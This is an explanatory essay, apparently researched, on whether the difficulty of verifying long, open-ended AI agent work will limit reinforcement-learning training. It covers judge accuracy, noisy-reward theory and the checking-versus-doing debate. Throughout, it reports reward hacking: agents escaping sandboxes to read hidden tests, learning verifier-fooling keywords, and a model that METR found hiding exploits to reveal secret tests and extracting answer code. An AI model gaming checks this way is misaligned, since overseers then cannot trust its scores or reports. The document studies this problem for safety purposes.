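# Arguments that checking long AI agent work will stop limiting training

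## What the verification bottleneck is and why some expect it to dissolve

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The score is called the reward. The verifier can be a software test, a proof checker, another model or a person.

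The verification bottleneck is the claim that a lack of affordable, trustworthy verifiers limits training on long tasks. The claim is strongest for work that would take a skilled person weeks and that has many acceptable results but no reference answer, such as a research project. Few people doubt that reinforcement learning works where checking is easy. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers now use it on all major general-purpose models, with striking results in domains with easily verified answers. The dispute is about other domains and whether the difficulty there will last.

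### How training by reward works

In a small training task, an agent might have to fix a bug so that a program passes its tests. The developer gives the agent an instruction and a copy of the code inside a closed computer environment. The agent makes, say, eight separate attempts. Each complete attempt, from instruction to final output, is a rollout. The verifier runs the tests and returns a reward of 1 for a rollout that passes and 0 for one that fails. An update then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the rollouts that passed more likely and the choices in those that failed less likely.

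Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training method, compares each rollout's reward with the group average. If two of the eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25 (the usual version then divides by the group's standard deviation). If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. So the agent learns from tasks that it sometimes solves, and only as far as the verifier distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

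A single reward at the end also doesn't show which of several hundred steps earned it, so training needs many rollouts to distinguish useful steps from lucky ones.

Mathematics answers and unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as it should) suit this procedure very well. A computer can compare a number or run a test in seconds, the ten-thousandth check takes no more work than the first, and everyone who runs it gets the same result. Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, described this pattern as the "verifier's law". *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, from the venture capital firm Wing, summarises the law as saying that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train on.

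A six-week research project has none of these properties. To judge one, an expert has to read the report, rerun some of the experiments and decide whether the question was worth six weeks. Competent reviewers may disagree, and some of the project's value may become clear only a year later, when others try to build on it. Suppose a developer wanted to train on a thousand such projects with eight rollouts each, and an expert needed one working day to review each output. One pass through the tasks would take 8,000 days of review, or about 32 person-years at 250 working days a year. These figures are invented, but even a tenth of that total would be a lot of expert time.

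Garg (2026), in *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, calls work of this sort "soft-verifiable" because scripts, tests and proofs capture only part of what makes it correct. Garg, who heads Theta Software, a company that builds training environments, argues that realistic tasks are hard to verify for reasons that have little to do with cost. They begin with incomplete information, so the agent has to explore. Exploration multiplies the valid answers a verifier must recognise, so a judge that compares each result with one reference solution will reject good work.

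### The argument and the premise each reply denies

The case for the bottleneck runs as follows:

1. Training an agent on a kind of work requires many graded rollouts of that kind of work.
2. Trustworthy grading of long open-ended work is slow, costly and open to dispute.
3. Agents learn to exploit the cheap substitutes for such grading.
4. So progress on long open-ended work will be slower than progress on work that a machine can check.

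The third premise refers to reward hacking, which means earning reward by satisfying the verifier without doing what the developer wanted. In Garg's example, a coding agent breaks out of its closed environment, reads the hidden test suite, and passes every test without solving the problem. With open-ended work, the exploit can be much milder. If a judge model tends to favour confident prose and tidy charts, training will teach the agent to produce them.

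The usual replies attack different premises:

- The reply that checking is easier than doing denies premise 2, because a reviewer could then judge in hours what took weeks to make.
- The reply that people or models can check long work in pieces also denies premise 2, because many short checks would replace one long and disputed judgment.
- The reply that verifiers improve along with the agents denies premise 3, because a judge that keeps getting better would close each exploit soon after an agent found it.
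- The reply that stronger models can grade weaker ones denies premise 3 too, on the ground that a weak agent will seldom find mistakes that a strong grader makes.
- The reply that agents can learn from self-critique (a model grades its own outputs) or self-play (copies of a model compete or set each other tasks) denies premise 2, because the model's own judgment or the result of the game would serve as the reward.

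Premises 2 and 3 have to be answered together, which makes the replies harder to sustain than the list suggests. Someone who shows that grading can be done with few resources must still show that agents will not learn to fool that kind of grader.

People also sometimes overstate the conclusion, which predicts slower progress and would need a further argument to predict a complete halt. Evidence of slow progress is also hard to interpret, because agents can fail at realistic work for reasons that no verifier would fix. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk abstract for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, attributes limited gains in research planning and strategic decisions to "verification asymmetry" and reports that agents could automate only about 2.5% of a set of real freelance jobs. But it also attributes 70–80% of failures in another test, of agents that work with images, to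 poor visual perception. Scale AI and Theta both sell training environments, so each has a commercial interest in the problem being serious and in better scoring being able to solve it.

### Three uses of checking

People who argue about the bottleneck often fail to distinguish between grading for training, an agent's checks on itself while it works, and a customer's decision to accept the result. All three could occur in a task Garg describes, in which an agent must read the logs from a failed software deployment, diagnose the fault, change the code and redeploy.

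While it works, the agent can reread the logs after each change and try something else if the error persists. A mistake at this point delays the repair. Training requires a separate judge to score the finished run. Garg wants this judge to inspect the live system with read-only access, since a record of the agent's commands shows what it requested, not what happened. The judge must deliver thousands of verdicts cheaply, and the agent will do more of whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Finally, the software's owner has to decide whether to accept the repair. She decides once, with money at stake, and may care about things the logs do not contain, such as whether the next engineer will understand the new code.

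A reply can therefore succeed for one use of checking and fail for another. A customer who has paid for six weeks of work can afford two days of expert review, but a developer cannot afford that for each of 8,000 rollouts, so "checking is easier than doing" may be true for accepting finished work but useless for training. Conversely, a judge that is right only somewhat more often than wrong may still give a usable training signal if its errors are random, but it is too unreliable for approving a bridge design. Self-checking can improve finished work without supplying any reward.

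Deciding whether to accept an agent's work is already a practical problem at the companies that build agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. The newsletter Faster, Please! says in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a new record for autonomous work will not by itself persuade firms to hand over control.

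### Amodei's reservation, an optimist and a sceptic

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why he expected transformative AI so soon (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Amodei put the chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. He attributed the rest to tasks that are hard to verify, which he called his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty". His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and writing a novel. He was "almost certain" that a reliable path exists even for these.

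Amodei thinks that training on verifiable tasks also improves performance on tasks that can't be verified, a reason not among the five replies above. This denies premise 1, because the graded rollouts would not need to be of the same kind of work. He compared this with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the internet and generalised much better. He said reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks. Patel objected that so much emphasis on verification suggests a lack of faith in generalisation, since people become good at things with and without checkable results. Amodei answered that substantial carry-over is already visible, and that the bad outcome would be for models to master the verifiable tasks but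 only some of the rest.

The comparison supports him less than it seems to. A broad scrape of the internet contains novels, mission plans and scientific papers, but an equally broad set of training tasks would have to include long open-ended projects with trustworthy grades, which are missing. He may still be right that general habits, like planning ahead or recovering from an error, carry over from code to research, but in that exchange he gave no measurement of how much they carry over.

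Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, mostly sides with Amodei on this point. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), he accepts that developers need verification to train directly on a task, but says the resulting models often do well on other tasks too, though not as well as on those they were trained on. He also thinks more work is verifiable than it seems, if one counts the verifiable parts of bigger jobs.

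The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more doubtful about what current systems can do. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) argues that benchmarks make models look more capable than they are because they favour tasks that can be scored mechanically. From company data, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam acknowledges that part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since benchmark times are based on generally skilled programmers and a specialist in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster.

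Naam's figures show that real work is harder for agents than benchmark work, but they do not show that missing verifiers are the cause, and some of OpenAI's data fit that explanation poorly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts agents' unaided success at 25% for writing the code that runs and serves its models, while TechRadar gives OpenAI's figure for communication tasks as 69%, although code is surely easier to test. Perhaps staff are more forgiving of a passable summary than of a passable program, or perhaps difficulty matters as much as checkability. Whatever the cause, OpenAI estimates that unaided success on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

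### Where measured time horizons stand

Forecasts about multi-week work rely heavily on a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research nonprofit METR, calculates it from more than a hundred software tasks. The time horizon does not measure how long an agent runs. Garg gives the example of recolouring a large spreadsheet, which might take an analyst days but which an agent might do by writing a short script.

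Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates of the length of task that models complete half the time: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), argued that success half the time is a low bar and that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years.

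METR has since extended the test, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 16-hour ceiling applies to the older tasks. The new suite includes much longer ones, but most of its human completion times are estimates, so figures above 16 hours are less reliable.

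Claims about multi-week work are still extrapolations. Going from a 40-hour week to a six-week project takes about 2.6 doublings, or a little over nine months if the reported pace holds. But that pace was measured mostly on work with a ready verifier. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) quotes METR's statement that every task in its original study was automatically scorable, which limits how open-ended the tasks could be. Both believers and doubters in the bottleneck would predict a rising curve on such tasks. The same caution applies to METR's study of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a major brake on progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion. It also reports that the underlying index measures easily verified tasks.

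The November update did include a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, although Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This improvement on work without an automatic check could come from carry-over, as Amodei expects, or from developers who have begun to train on similar work with judge models. We can't tell which from the scores alone. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because the shortage of graders that limits training also limits measurement.

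## How accurate a verifier must be to train on

Every verifier of long agent work makes mistakes, so the argument that checking limits training depends on how many mistakes, and what kinds, a verifier can make before training fails. The agent's success rate, p, is the share of its outputs that are correct. The verifier's true acceptance rate, a, is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. A perfect verifier has a = 1 and f = 0, while one that flips a coin has a = f = 0.5.

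### How far to trust an acceptance

Out of all rollouts, a share pa are correct and pass the verifier, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass anyway. So the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The agent's success rate matters as much as the verifier's accuracy. An agent that seldom succeeds produces mostly wrong work, and the verifier will accept a lot of it even if f is small.

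Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, measured a and f for AI judges of computer work. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions, where carrying out one meant failing the other, and recorded themselves doing both. Each recording is a success when shown with its own instruction and becomes a failure that looks finished when the instructions are swapped. In one 115-step example, the annotator designs a logo in two image editors and draws a pentagon where the swapped instruction asks for a triangle, but the recolouring and exporting that follow match that instruction.

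The annotators produced 850 recordings from 425 pairs. After review, 1,373 items remained in the benchmark (523 successes and 850 failures), with a median of 121 steps. The swap worked as the researchers intended. When they withheld the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B called about 99% of the recordings successful, whether matched or swapped.

Eleven models served as judges. Some received the whole recording in a single request, and others worked as agents that opened screenshots and logs with tools. The best agentic judge was GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software. On the 528 items in the hard part of the benchmark, it accepted 71.8% of the successes and rejected 90.0% of the failures, so a = 0.718 and f = 0.100. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two percentages, was 80.9%.

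Suppose a developer used this judge on an agent whose outputs resembled the benchmark. If the agent succeeded half the time, about 88% of the accepted outputs would be correct. If it succeeded 10% of the time, only about 44% would be. For 90% of the weaker agent's accepted outputs to be correct, f would have to fall below 1%.

The table applies the formula to four of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested on the hard items.

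| Judge | a | f | a − f | Correct among accepted, p = 50% | Correct among accepted, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, agentic | 0.718 | 0.100 | 0.618 | 88% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, agentic | 0.656 | 0.103 | 0.553 | 86% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, agentic | 0.767 | 0.246 | 0.521 | 76% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole recording | 0.938 | 0.385 | 0.553 | 71% | 21% |

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a verifier is right when it accepts work. Gemini and Qwen have nearly the same balanced accuracy (77.7% and 77.6%), but with a weak agent, Gemini's acceptances are about twice as likely to be right as Qwen's.

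The researchers used three open-weight models to select the hard items. Each model gave eight verdicts per item, and an item counted as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. GPT-5.5 reached 92.6% on the easier items. The failures also come from competent people who completed a slightly different task, not from agents. They lack the loops, crashes and stalls that make many real agent failures easy to spot, so f may be lower on ordinary agent output. But training pushes an agent towards work that looks finished, so near misses like these may resemble what a judge sees late in training. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and later models may judge better.

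The short length of the recordings is the more serious limit for multi-week work. The 850 recordings total 166 hours, or about 12 minutes each. Even at that length, reviewers excluded 327 of the 850 candidate successes because they could not resolve their doubts about them. Open-ended research projects would presumably raise more such doubts, and a developer can't drop every doubtful project from training. The human review passes took a little over three hours per recording, while a verdict from GPT-5.5 cost about 40 cents, so developers will obviously be tempted to rely on the model.

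### Why random errors mostly slow learning

A judge can be useful for training even if most of its approvals are wrong. A batch that is 44% correct is still far better than the agent's initial 10%. If the agent learned to reproduce exactly the mix of correct and incorrect work that GPT-5.5 accepted, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, three rounds of training would raise the agent's success rate from 10% to 44%, then 85%, then 98%.

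The general argument takes two lines. With a reward of 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, the agent's expected reward is

R = pa + (1 − p)f = f + (a − f)p

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights in the direction that raises R fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient and write ∇R. If a and f are constants, then

∇R = (a − f)∇p

A perfect verifier would give the gradient ∇p. The flawed verifier gives a gradient in the same direction, multiplied by a − f, which is 0.618 for GPT-5.5 on the hard items. The separate f term drops out because it adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does. In practice, random false acceptances fall on unrelated wrong outputs, so training doesn't consistently reinforce any particular mistake.

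Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for Group Relative Policy Optimization. In their model, an agent trained with a − f above zero eventually reaches the same accuracy as with clean rewards, but takes longer. If a − f is zero, its accuracy drifts, and if a − f is negative, its accuracy falls. They tested this by training a small Qwen model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, and found the predicted turning point at zero. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, showed that if a − f is positive, a developer can also reweight the updates so that, on average, they point in the same direction as the gradient from clean rewards.

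The slowdown can be large when success rates are low, as they are when training on long tasks begins. Rad and colleagues' formula gives the average gap between the signals for correct and wrong outputs as (a − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. With GPT-5.5's rates, that gap is 63% of what a perfect verifier would give when the success rate p is 50%, 50% when p is 10%, and 20% when p is 1%.

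Experiments mostly support the theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed in the same study with 30% flipped, which the simple theory does not predict. Developers also have fixed budgets and often add a penalty that keeps the agent close to its starting behaviour (a KL penalty). Under such conditions, random errors lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in another study, although an unusual training set-up may explain part of that loss. At equal a − f, false acceptances also did more damage than false rejections, so a developer choosing between Gemini and Qwen in the table should probably prefer Gemini, even though the simple theory rates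 them equally.

### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

The analysis so far assumes that f stays constant as the agent changes. But real judges miss some kinds of failure more than others, so f depends on which failures the agent produces. On the full AgentHorizon benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected the recording and named the right kind of failure in 78% of cases where the main goal went unmet, but in only 24% of cases where the goal was met with a harmful side effect, such as a message posted to the wrong channel. Some of that gap comes from cases where GPT-5.5 rejected the recording but named the wrong kind of failure, but the gap still makes a constant f hard to believe.

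Let F be the average false acceptance rate over the wrong outputs that the agent currently produces. F now depends on the agent's weights, and the gradient gains a term:

∇R = (a − F)∇p + (1 − p)∇F

The new term rewards the agent for replacing mistakes the verifier catches with mistakes it misses. The term's weight, 1 − p, is largest when the agent mostly fails.

With GPT-5.5's rates, an agent can earn more reward by fooling the judge than by improving at the task. An agent with a 10% success rate earns an average reward of 0.16. If it improves to 50%, it earns 0.41. If it stays at 10% but finds a style of wrong output that the judge accepts 60% of the time, it earns 0.61. Flawless work would earn only 0.718, because the judge rejects more than a quarter of correct outputs. A style of wrong output that the judge accepts 75% of the time would therefore earn more than flawless work. Once the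 agent relies on it, a − F is negative and training works against correct outputs.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this under controlled conditions. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where they could always compute the true answer, and planted specific faults in the verifier. Random errors delayed learning. When the verifier accepted any output that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The results differed because a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum, whereas the model that learned to write "python" wrote code it could not run and made up the result.

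The verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues also had the verifier accept answers close to the true value, either on both sides or on one side only. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more harm, apparently because it taught the models to err consistently in one direction. Rejecting correct answers did much less harm. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

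For faults that caused a plateau, using the true answers in one training step out of ten was mostly enough to make up for the bad verifier. The "python" fault needed them every second step. Checking that often on multi-week projects would mean paying experts to review about half the training data, so checking would still limit training.

Gupta and Joshi describe similar cases with ordinary judge models and no planted keywords. In one, training against a judge that wrongly favored stock openings ended with 94% of outputs reading "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Gupta and Joshi also report that judges at or below 81% accuracy pushed an agent below its starting point, while judges at 92% or above improved it. A judge with 81% accuracy should have helped if its errors were purely random, so the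 harm suggests that the errors had a pattern. GPT-5.5's 80.9% on the hard items is in the harmful range, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and the accuracy measures differ.

However, not every false acceptance is exploitable. Leaky unit tests in one coding study inflated the training reward by about eight points without hurting accuracy on new problems, and the inflation did not grow over 800 steps. Training can reinforce a trick only after an agent happens to find it. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents on long tasks while measuring verifier errors, so nobody knows how often agents would find such tricks in week-long work. An agent that acts for days has many more chances to find one, but tricks may be harder to repeat when every project is different.

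### Choosing the best of many attempts

Developers also use verifiers for best-of-N selection, in which an agent makes N attempts and the one the verifier rates highest becomes the output or an example for further training. If the verifier answers only yes or no, the acceptance formula gives the limit on the selected attempt's accuracy. With GPT-5.5's rates and an agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time, a random pick from the accepted attempts is correct about 44% of the time, and making more attempts doesn't raise that figure.

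For verifiers that give a graded score, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a neat result. Assume that true quality G and the verifier's score P both follow a normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of r. Then G can be written as rP plus an independent random part that averages zero. Selection looks only at P, so it does nothing for the random part, and the expected quality of the chosen attempt is

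r × (the expected highest score among N attempts)

A perfect verifier has r = 1, so the flawed one yields r times the perfect verifier's gain. At r = 0.5, making up the lost half takes many more attempts, because high scores quickly become rare. To match a perfect verifier that picks from 4 attempts, a verifier with r = 0.5 must pick from about 32. To match one that picks from 16, it needs nearly 3,000, which is infeasible when each attempt is a six-week project.

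Reddy M and Karmakar report that the formula did not hold on less tidy data. In a larger test, in which the verifier had to choose among short computer programs, a verifier with r of about 0.5 delivered only 32% of the perfect verifier's result at N = 4,096, less than the formula predicted. Language models judging real code did better than it predicted, which shows that a judge can be poor at scoring in general and still good at recognising the best attempt. Their correlation with correctness was about 0.12, but they delivered roughly three-quarters of the perfect verifier's result at N = 32.

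Selection yields much less than r times the gain when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors, though rare, are far more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes selection for ever higher scores when each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error has a light tail and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected outputs keeps rising. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, a very high score almost always reflects a huge error, and expected quality falls back to that of an unselected output. Selection can lower expected quality below that baseline only if error and quality are linked, for instance because the flashiest reports are also the least careful.

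Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. A bounded score, such as a yes or no, rules out the catastrophic case they describe. The danger is greater for graders that estimate something open-ended, like the scientific value of a project. If such a grader fails to detect a fabricated breakthrough, the fabrication could outscore every honest result in the batch.

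### Letting real outcomes settle the reward

Reddy M and Karmakar propose to avoid relying on fallible judges by having agents state their reasoning as claims with probabilities, which later events can prove right or wrong. A learned model estimates the outcome and supplies an immediate reward. Only the real outcome, once it arrives, settles the claim and corrects the model.

One experiment tested part of the idea on a small language model learning to write Python. The reward came from a simple model that guessed from surface features whether a program would pass its tests. When this reward model was left unchanged for 400 training steps, the scores it gave kept rising, while the true pass rate rose to about 62% and then fell to 6%. When it was refitted every 25 steps using real test results from 10% of recent programs, the final pass rate was 40%, close to the 46% from running every test.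 Using corrections from a judge model instead of real tests gave 29%. Each condition was run only once, and a warning signal that was expected to reveal reward hacking did not.

The experiment supports correcting the reward model regularly with real results, but it doesn't test the harder case where results arrive slowly, because a unit test settles a claim in seconds. The reward model needed 15 corrections in 400 steps. If each correction took a year because it depended on whether other scientists could build on a finding, the same run would take 15 years. Between corrections, the agent would be training against an outdated reward, the condition that ended at 6%. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest training on the past instead, by giving a system only the papers and data available up to some date and scoring its claims against what happened next. This removes the wait when the claims are forecasts,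 but the historical record has no results for a new experiment that the agent designed.

The proposal looks promising where outcomes come quickly, as in making software run faster. Luck in the outcomes is mostly random error, so it should mainly make learning slower. But the claim that reality "cannot be gamed, only predicted" is too strong. As the paper acknowledges elsewhere, an agent could tamper with the measurements, delay settlement or stake only easy claims.

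Models already tamper with measurement on tasks that are scored automatically. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left.

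METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and other evidence led it to think the model was not far ahead of its rivals. All three were calculated from the same agent work, so the scoring rule alone changed the result by a factor of more than 20. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any exploit it missed still counts as a success.

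## Is checking long work easier than doing it?

A verifier can be accurate enough to train on but cost too much to run thousands of times. The most intuitive argument that cost won't be a problem is that people can usually recognise good work with far less effort than it took to produce.

### Puzzles and certificates

Puzzles are the strongest support for this reply. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Factoring is a more extreme case. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to find them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second, and internet security depends on that difference.

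Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no problems with quickly checkable solutions. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" case has a certificate, a piece of supporting information that a computer can check quickly. In symbols, there is a checking program V such that

x is a "yes" case if and only if some short w exists with V(x, w) = accept

For sudoku, x is the printed puzzle and w is the completed grid. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length of w and the running time of V grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of x. Trying every possible certificate would take too long, since even a 300-bit certificate has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most experts believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

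The time it takes to check a certificate doesn't depend on how long someone searched for it. A mathematician may spend five years on failed approaches before writing a 20-page proof, but the referee reads only the 20 pages. If a six-week project is mostly search, and its result comes with everything needed to judge it, then checking should take less time relative to the work as projects get longer, contrary to the bottleneck argument, in which the longest projects are the hardest to grade.

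The second "if" is the difficult one. Unlike a proof, which contains its own evidence, a report on an experiment contains the experimenter's account of the evidence. A reviewer who doubts that account has to go back to the data or repeat the experiment.

### Wei's five conditions and the website

The "verifier's law" ties ease of training to ease of checking. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

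1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank several solutions to one problem.

Wei's model case is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many candidate solutions and keeps improving those that score well. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement almost instantly, and smaller is better, so the problem has all five properties. Checking a six-week research project is clearly neither fast nor easy to scale, and reviewers may disagree about the other three properties.

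Wei concludes that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. But his law predicts slow progress on other tasks, as do people who believe checking is a bottleneck. He also doesn't think checking is always easier than doing the work. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

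His evidence for the law has a selection problem. He notes that AI has so far solved most benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

Wei's boldest example of cheap checking is a website like Instagram. A team of engineers needs many years to write the code, he says, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works properly. A layperson can certainly verify some of it:

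| Property | What ten minutes of clicking shows | What a proper check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic functions | Photos upload and the feed loads | Tests on unusual devices and inputs |
| Behaviour under load | How the site responds to one visitor | Simulated traffic from millions of users |
| Security | The login page refuses a wrong password | A search for every way around the login |
| Maintainability | Nothing | Engineers who read the code or try to change it |

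A quick check will usually miss a rare fault. Suppose a photo site fails on one upload in 10,000. A tester who uploads 50 photos has about a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure, and would need about 30,000 uploads for a 95% chance. If the site handled 100 million uploads a day, it would lose 10,000 of them.

The engineers presumably spent a good part of those years on load, security and maintainability. The example therefore compares the effort of doing the whole job with the effort of checking one part of it. That partial check may be enough for someone deciding whether to open an account. But if it determined the reward in training, an agent would get the same reward for a site that leaks private photos as for a secure one, and the leaky site is easier to build.

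### Wentworth and Christiano on hidden flaws

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued against the general principle that checking is easier than doing in his post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He debated it at length in the comments with Paul Christiano, who has worked for years on how people could supervise capable AI systems. Wentworth's first point was that NP supports the principle only by definition. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can show that checking is easier than solving only for problems where checking is already easy.

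He then gave a counterexample. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is trivial, since it can just print one word. But no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. Even a very short program can be too hard to check. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since 1742, is false.

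Christiano replied that most people's intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from everyday experience of delegating, not from NP. It's easier to review a paper than to write one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A customer who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller one instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, a client who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

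Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful work offers little protection against an adversary, because a program designed to deceive would look fine and the client would have no reason to return it. He also thought the everyday examples were a biased sample, because people prefer to outsource work that is easy to check. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to find every mistake. He suggested that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake carried a death sentence.

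Christiano replied that by that standard nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful probability of catching bad work. He accepted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, and thought this was because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to look everywhere. But someone who is shown a real flaw can usually confirm it quickly, and AI systems can help find it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, similarly argues that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large code base but can much more easily judge whether a bug that a second model points out is real. Proposals for debate between models also build on this idea.

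The two then disagreed about whether some flaws remain hard to recognise even after someone points them out. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth said that people would usually miss counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any proves little. He pointed to juries, which hear each side attack the other's case and are still unreliable. Christiano thought the question could be tested, for example by looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and then left the discussion. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess was still that their views differ because they disagree about how easy verification is.

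Christiano's argument is stronger than Wentworth's for ordinary delegation, where a client can choose what to accept and can tolerate a few mistakes. Training is closer to Wentworth's adversarial case, even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because training rewards whatever passes the check, and some of that work will have faults the checker can't see.

### Proving a flaw and proving there are none

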